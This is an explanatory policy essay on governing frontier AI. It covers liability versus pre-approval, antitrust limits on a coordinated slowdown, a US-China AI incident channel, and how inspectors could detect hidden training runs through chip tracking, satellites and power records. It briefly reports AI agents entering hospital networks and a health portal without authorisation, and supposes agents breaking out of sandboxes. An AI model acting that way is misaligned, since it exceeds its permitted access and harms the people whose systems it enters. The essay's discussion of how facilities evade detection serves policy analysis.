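A single federal law would be better than three or four state laws if it were at least as strict. When Illinois' governor, JB Pritzker, signed SB 315, he said that Congress and the president should pass something similar but that many of them are "captive to special interests", according to WTTW's *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks* (2026). Illinois lets developers follow a federal incident-reporting scheme instead of its own law only if that scheme also requires independent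 audits. Congress could likewise override state laws only on subjects where it has set its own duty.

#### Antitrust law

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a coordinated slowdown in September, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. If their companies signed a contract to delay their next models, they could break American antitrust law, which bans agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Acting for the sake of safety may not be a defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding and rejected the argument that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings.

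Rivals can usually share warnings about a security flaw, agree on how to measure a model's abilities, or lobby together for a law without legal risk. An agreement to release nothing before a certain date looks much more like a cartel limiting supply. Congress could remove the doubt with a narrow antitrust exemption for safety measures, supervised by officials who can end it. Without that exemption, a company that wants its rivals to slow down has to ask the government to make them, and the US government has shown little interest in doing so.

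#### Influence over the regulator

A regulator is captured when it comes to serve the companies it oversees. California has a lot to lose by offending AI companies. The state attracted $366 billion in AI-related venture capital in 2026, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this money helped turn a budget deficit into a surplus, according to the L.A. Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). California sued OpenAI anyway, which is fairly good evidence that the companies haven't captured the attorney general.

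The evidence from the legislature is more mixed. Besides cutting SB 53's penalties, legislators narrowed the definitions of some incidents to those that cause actual harm, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, and made assessments of internal use confidential. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law. That could mean the law requires little of them, or that they want their less careful rivals to face the same audits.

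People also move between regulators and the companies they oversee. Of those who worked on the Carnegie report on implementing SB 53 (Ziosi et al.), one writer has since joined Anthropic, another has joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. The field is so small that banning all such moves would leave regulators with almost nobody to hire. A more practical limit is to make officials wait a year before joining a company they have regulated.

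### Do the rules protect the biggest companies?

The usual objection to frontier rules is that only large companies can afford to comply. If compliance costs $10 million a year regardless of a company's size, it takes 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company that earns $20 billion and 2 per cent at one that earns $500 million. Incumbents may then welcome the rules because they keep challengers out. The EU's fines can also fall harder on small companies. The maximum is 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so it exceeds 3 per cent for any company with a turnover below €500 million. A start-up with €10 million in revenue could in theory owe more than it earned that year.

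The American laws mostly avoid burdening newcomers, because the heavier duties, such as publishing a framework or hiring an auditor, apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. The threshold probably won't discourage growth, since few investors would give up a larger business to avoid a $10 million cost. The objection that rules favour established companies is stronger for rules that don't exist yet, such as compulsory licences, because those companies could help write the tests and a newcomer might wait months for a decision.

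The other objection is that rules slow useful work. A month's delay to a model that helps chemists find drugs may lead to deaths that are harder to see than those from an accident. Fist and colleagues are unsure whether slowing frontier development would do more good than harm, and they limit themselves to measures that pass five tests. A measure should target only activities that could cause serious and irreversible harm, avoid slowing the spread of existing AI, and have few downsides if the feared risks never appear. It should also not put cautious laboratories at a disadvantage or create a regulator that somebody could misuse, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

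Incident reports and monitoring during training do well on these tests, since neither takes anything away from people who use today's models. Compulsory approval before every release does badly. The American fines arguably fail the fourth test, because a company that breaks its framework and pays $1 million is better off than one that follows its own.

The larger the possible harm, the more delay is worth accepting. If a month's delay costs society $1 billion in lost benefits, it is worthwhile only if it prevents at least that much expected damage. Preventing a $1 billion accident would justify the delay only if the accident were otherwise certain to happen. For a $1 trillion disaster, lowering the probability by 0.1 percentage points would be enough. People who disagree about AI rules often accept this arithmetic but disagree about whether a trillion-dollar disaster is a real possibility.

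### Approval before or liability after

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, opposed the coordinated slowdown and pointed out that developers carry enormous liability if their models do damage. On this view, officials needn't approve anything, because fear of lawsuits will make companies careful. An advantage of liability is that it lets the developer, which usually knows more about its model than any official does, choose the cheapest way to prevent harm.

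Liability works badly when a company can't pay for all the harm it causes, one of two problems the economist Steven Shavell identified in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984). Suppose a developer with $100 billion in assets takes a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the developer can lose only its assets, so its expected loss is $100 million. A company that thought only of its own money would refuse to spend $200 million on a precaution that removed the risk, although doing so would spare society $1 billion in expected damage. Insurance doesn't solve this, since no insurer could pay $1 trillion either.

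In the second situation, the victims never sue successfully. A person harmed by a terrorist who used a modified AI model would have to prove that the model made a difference and that the developer should have prevented the harm. The new state laws don't make this easier. The laws in New York and Illinois give victims no right to sue over violations, and New York's preserves the developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible.

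OpenAI's leaders have compared AI safeguards to road design and seat belt laws, which made cars safe enough for wide use without stopping people from driving. The comparison works for harms that come one at a time, because people can learn from each accident before the next one, but it works poorly for an irreversible harm such as an engineered pandemic, when they would learn too late to prevent the damage.

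Approval can be no more reliable than the tests behind it. Passing a test proves much less than failing one, so an official might end up approving nearly everything or blocking many harmless models. Government approval could also make courts more lenient toward a developer whose model later did harm.

It therefore makes sense to require approval only for steps that a developer can't reverse. The clearest case is publishing the weights of a model close to a danger threshold, because no later order can recall the copies. If the model stays on the developer's servers, officials can rely on liability and on their power to withdraw it, provided they can do so within days. California sued four months after the attack on Hugging Face, and any court order will take longer.

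## Could the norms hold between rival states?

A developer has to obey a court order to withdraw a model, but no court has that power over both the United States and China. The International Court of Justice can hear a case against a state only if that state consents, and both countries can veto enforcement by the UN Security Council.

Much of the work that a rival would most want to inspect is secret. A government might let foreign inspectors into a commercial data centre, but it has strong reasons to keep them out of a military one.

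A state also gains most from cheating when the other side complies. If two states agree to stop some kind of training, the one that secretly continues may gain a lead it could not have won in an open race. Suppose a state gains G if it cheats undetected and loses L if it is caught. It has reason to comply only if its chance of getting caught is above G/(G + L). If G is twice L, that chance has to be above two in three. The same condition applies to companies, but a legislature can raise L for a company by passing a law. For a state, L is mostly sanctions, lost trade and the end of the agreement, so compliance depends much more on detection.

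### What could a rival accept and check?

Rival states could most easily accept a transparency norm for incidents that affect them. A government that receives a warning about an AI agent in its hospital network can compare the warning with its own logs. But it can't check what the sender left out, and the sender has reason to omit details, since a full account may reveal how capable the model is.

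Testability is harder for rival states to accept, because a tester with deep access learns how the model works. Even British testers' access to the newest American models came into doubt in 2026, so Chinese testers have little hope of getting access. The two governments could still exchange test methods, although a method that draws out a model's hacking ability also helps a state that wants to use that ability. Each can already test the other's open-weight models without permission, as American and British testers did with China's Kimi K3.

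How well a rival can check a containment promise depends on the promise. If a state promises to keep its AI agents out of a rival's power grid, the rival may notice an intrusion but may not know whose agent it was or whether anyone gave the order. Satellites can help check a limit on the size of training runs as long as those runs need large buildings. A promise to keep humans in charge of military decisions is almost impossible to check, because nobody outside the command can tell whether an officer weighed a machine's recommendation or just clicked to accept it.

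### The dialogue and the incident channel

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Washington to set up a communication channel for AI incidents, start a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, and speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

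The channel's main purpose is to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A phone call may not be enough, because a government that had ordered an attack could also blame a runaway agent. The caller would need evidence, such as logs showing when the operator noticed the agent and what the operator did to stop it. Those logs could reveal how the operator monitors its agents. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told the US broadcaster VOA that whether the channel lasts would depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

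The November round mostly produced statements of principle. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained how this would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) carried the Chinese account, in which Xi called on both countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control.

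Bessent had also expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Five days after the summit, in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), Gilad Abiri was still proposing that they discuss developers' duties before release next, which suggests that the presidents had not settled the subject. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two governments had set the dialogue's next session for 27 November. The outcome of that session is not known.

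#### What would trigger a call?

The two governments have not yet agreed on what counts as an incident. Triolo told VOA that one likely trigger was an agent accessing websites or other internet resources in either country without authorisation. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If an American agent opened files on a Chinese health portal, as one did in Australia, the intrusion would count under Triolo's definition, but under Chan's only if it caused serious harm.

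A government also can't report incidents it doesn't know about. Triolo said that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. The American system has a large gap, because reports to federal agencies are voluntary and state laws mostly cover death, injury or catastrophe. If Beijing called about the health portal, an American official could honestly say they knew nothing about it.

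#### The Chinese position

The Chinese foreign ministry wants the United Nations to have the central role in governing AI but is willing to continue its dialogue with the United States, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：各方应携手促进人工智能发展和治理 不应当搞封闭排他小圈子* (2026) reported that when ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning was asked in November about an AI declaration signed by the United States and nine other countries, she called AI the common wealth of humanity and objected to closed and exclusive circles. A UN process would give Beijing more influence than a coalition that Washington assembled without China, but it would probably take much longer to agree on anything precise.

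The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state-linked think tank in Beijing, has proposed that countries agree on shared terms for risks and on levels of response instead of fixed red lines. These levels could help define which incidents trigger contact between states. At the lowest level, for example, technical staff might exchange a short notice within three days when an AI agent enters a foreign system without causing harm. A hospital shutdown could require a call between senior officials the same day. At the highest level, an incident involving nuclear command systems would go straight to the countries' leaders, as Melanie Sisson of Brookings has urged.

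A scale of responses suits rivals better than red lines in one respect, because a state can admit to a minor incident without admitting that it broke an agreement. But two governments could classify an incident correctly, inform each other on time and still continue the training that caused it. To prevent that, some level on the scale would have to require a pause, and agreeing on that level would probably be as hard as agreeing on a red line.

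### How outsiders could find a training run

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) examines how states could enforce limits on AI training through the hardware it needs. Its principle is that if anyone has enough computing capacity to break an agreement, that capacity must be under the agreement's control regime. States therefore have to stop anyone from acquiring new chips outside the regime, find existing chips outside it, and prevent monitored chips from escaping its limits.

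New chips are the easiest to track, because few companies can make them. TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, ASML alone makes the most advanced lithography machines, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Inspectors could record each chip at the factory and follow it to a data centre. But TSMC is Taiwanese, ASML is Dutch, and none of the three memory companies is Chinese. The United States already restricts China's access to chips, and in November it added limits on renting them remotely, which Beijing opposed. Chinese officials may well see a chip registry as another export control. China is also building its own chips, and the better it gets at this, the less inspectors will learn from TSMC's records.

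Existing chips are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It located the buildings for only 15 per cent of all the chips, but it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that further work could trace many of the rest, leaving on the order of a million chips unaccounted for.

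Cooling equipment may reveal an unknown data centre. A facility with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips occupies only about 2,000 square metres, but it draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling towers or large chillers. In the United States, just 3 per cent of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. The cooling equipment for 1,000 chips looks like a hospital's or a supermarket's, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

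Electricity records can also help, but a steady load of 10 megawatts could belong to a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. An inspecting state needs the local utility's cooperation to see those records, whereas it can use satellites without permission. Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders can't fully rule out even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips if its owner is actively hiding it.

Inside a declared data centre, inspectors could install tamper-proof cameras, measure power and network traffic, and rerun part of a declared training job to see whether the results match. If they were still unsure, they could cut the power. Koopmanschap and Barten think this would be enough to prevent violations there, but they assume that states have let the inspectors in.

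Almost all of this evidence concerns whether a run exists, how large it is and whether its owner declared it. That would help enforce a transparency norm, because a state that declared two large clusters and built three would risk discovery. It would do little to enforce the testing and containment norms. A power meter can't show whether a new model can design a pathogen, and an agent that breaks out of its sandbox needn't use more electricity than one that stays inside. To check a model's abilities or its containment, a rival would need test results and logs, which states are much less willing to share than the location of a building.

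### When a threshold stops working

Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the threshold at which a policy stops being effective. They put this point at roughly 10,000 H100 chips or the equivalent for detecting undisclosed facilities, if nobody is trying to conceal the facilities. The threshold that states need to enforce will probably fall towards this point, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less computing power.

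Suppose a dangerous capability currently takes 10²⁶ operations, and the requirement falls to a third of its previous level each year. Both numbers are invented. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second completes about 3.1 × 10²¹ in 90 days, so a 90-day run would need about 32,000 chips.

| Years from now | Operations needed | Chips for a 90-day run | Power | What an outsider might see |
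|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 MW | Large cooling equipment, visible to satellites |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 11,000 | 11 MW | The same, close to the breaking point |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 3,600 | 3.6 MW | Probably no cooling towers |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 1,200 | 1.2 MW | Chillers like a hospital's |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²³ | 130 | 0.13 MW | Little more than a large container |

If the legal threshold stays at 10²⁶, a state can build the dangerous model after one year without breaking the agreement. If the threshold falls along with the compute needed to build that model, inspectors soon have to look for facilities they can't distinguish from ordinary buildings. A patient violator can use a facility that small even sooner, because a run that lasts 360 days instead of 90 needs only about 8,000 chips at the start.

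The figure of 10,000 chips rests on a single analysis of public data, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Chip tracking is also less affected by lower thresholds, because inspectors record each chip individually. If they had recorded every new chip from the start of an agreement, they would only need to search for chips made before it. States that expect to want such an agreement therefore have a reason to start tracking early, because each year without tracking adds to the number of chips inspectors may later have to find.

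### From notification to a halt

A notification regime doesn't require either state to slow down, admit inspectors or reveal a model's weights, and either can leave without losing much. It might prevent a war over a misunderstanding, but it doesn't limit what the two states build. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, has said that the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can accommodate.

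*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) goes much further, proposing a treaty that would stop progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, while leaving current AI applications in use. It defines superintelligence as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, whereas US agencies use the word for AI in general. The team works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit, and thinks superintelligence could lead to human extinction.

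A council led by the United States and China would run the agreement. The agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval and monitoring for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. States would find existing chips, move them to monitored sites and track new ones. They would also ban research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify. Members could sanction states that refused to comply and, if necessary, disrupt their development of superintelligence.

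At the speed assumed above, a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 320 chips for 90 days, far fewer than satellites can reliably find. Scher and colleagues recognize that satellites wouldn't be enough, so they also rely on intelligence agencies, sales records, mandatory reporting, whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. They believe the regime would be technically sufficient if states adopted it today, but acknowledge that better AI or new methods could weaken it.

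They also admit that the treaty would mean giving up the American lead, forgoing some of AI's benefits and creating some risk of authoritarianism, and that the political will for it does not exist. They accept these drawbacks because they consider even a 10 per cent chance of extinction unacceptable. Someone who thinks the chance is one in a million could agree with every technical detail and still reject the treaty. But the United States would gain little by stopping alone, since Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months.

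#### Could anyone verify a ban on research?

A halt would need to limit research as well as computing power, because better algorithms can offset limits on computing power. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help verify limits on research. Research is hard to monitor because it can be done on a very small scale. Scher cites a 2025 study by Peter Barnett, which found that about half of the algorithmic innovations used in two prominent models needed fewer than eight H100 chips to develop. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small.

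Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. States could pay whistleblowers and offer their families asylum. For companies that inspectors know about, he prefers automated checks, such as a program that reads research code and reports only suspected violations, so that inspectors needn't see the rest. Inspectors could also check large training runs for unfamiliar methods. A secret team might discover a better algorithm on a few chips, but it could not use it on a large monitored cluster without risking detection.

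These measures work best while research needs people. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers are relevant to frontier development, few enough for a government to watch. If AI systems take over the work, a secret project would mainly need chips, and it would have far fewer employees who might report it. Scher acknowledges that a government could also use some of the measures, such as employee monitoring, search warrants and lie detectors, to suppress political opponents or legitimate research.

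States could go a step beyond notification without accepting any of this. Each could declare its data centres above 10 megawatts and the large training runs in them. Its rival could check the list of buildings by satellite, but would have to take the declared use of the chips largely on trust.

### Where the nuclear comparison fails

People often compare proposals for monitoring AI to nuclear safeguards, under which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. The comparison works fairly well for chips, because they come from a few factories and inspectors can count them.

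Nuclear-style material accounting doesn't work for model weights. If a plant should hold 100 kilograms of plutonium and inspectors find 92, they know that eight are missing, about enough for a bomb by the IAEA's estimate. If somebody copies a model's weights, the original is still complete, so inspectors would find nothing missing. The computing needed for a dangerous model will also probably fall every year, while the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays about the same. Handling uranium leaves particles that inspectors can pick up with a swab long afterwards, but a training run can leave no physical trace in the room once the operator has wiped the disks.

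The nuclear non-proliferation treaty requires comprehensive inspections of states without nuclear weapons, but lets the five recognised nuclear powers, including the United States and China, choose which civilian sites to offer for inspection. An AI treaty, by contrast, would have to apply its strictest inspections to those two countries, because they have the most advanced models.

Treaties between nuclear rivals are a closer precedent, but their recent record is discouraging. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic weapons, ended in February 2026. In November the United States, Russia and China agreed to discuss nuclear risks but set no timetable for binding talks on reducing their arsenals, according to Elbalad News' *اتفاق ثلاثي بين أمريكا وروسيا والصين لخفض المخاطر النووية وزيادة إمدادات النفط* (2026). Small data centres are also much harder to count from space than missile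 silos.

The Chemical Weapons Convention may be a better model, since many chemicals, like AI chips, have mostly civilian uses. It lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, and the host has no right to refuse. Scher points out that no country has used this power, so nobody knows whether a major state would open a military site to its rival's inspectors.
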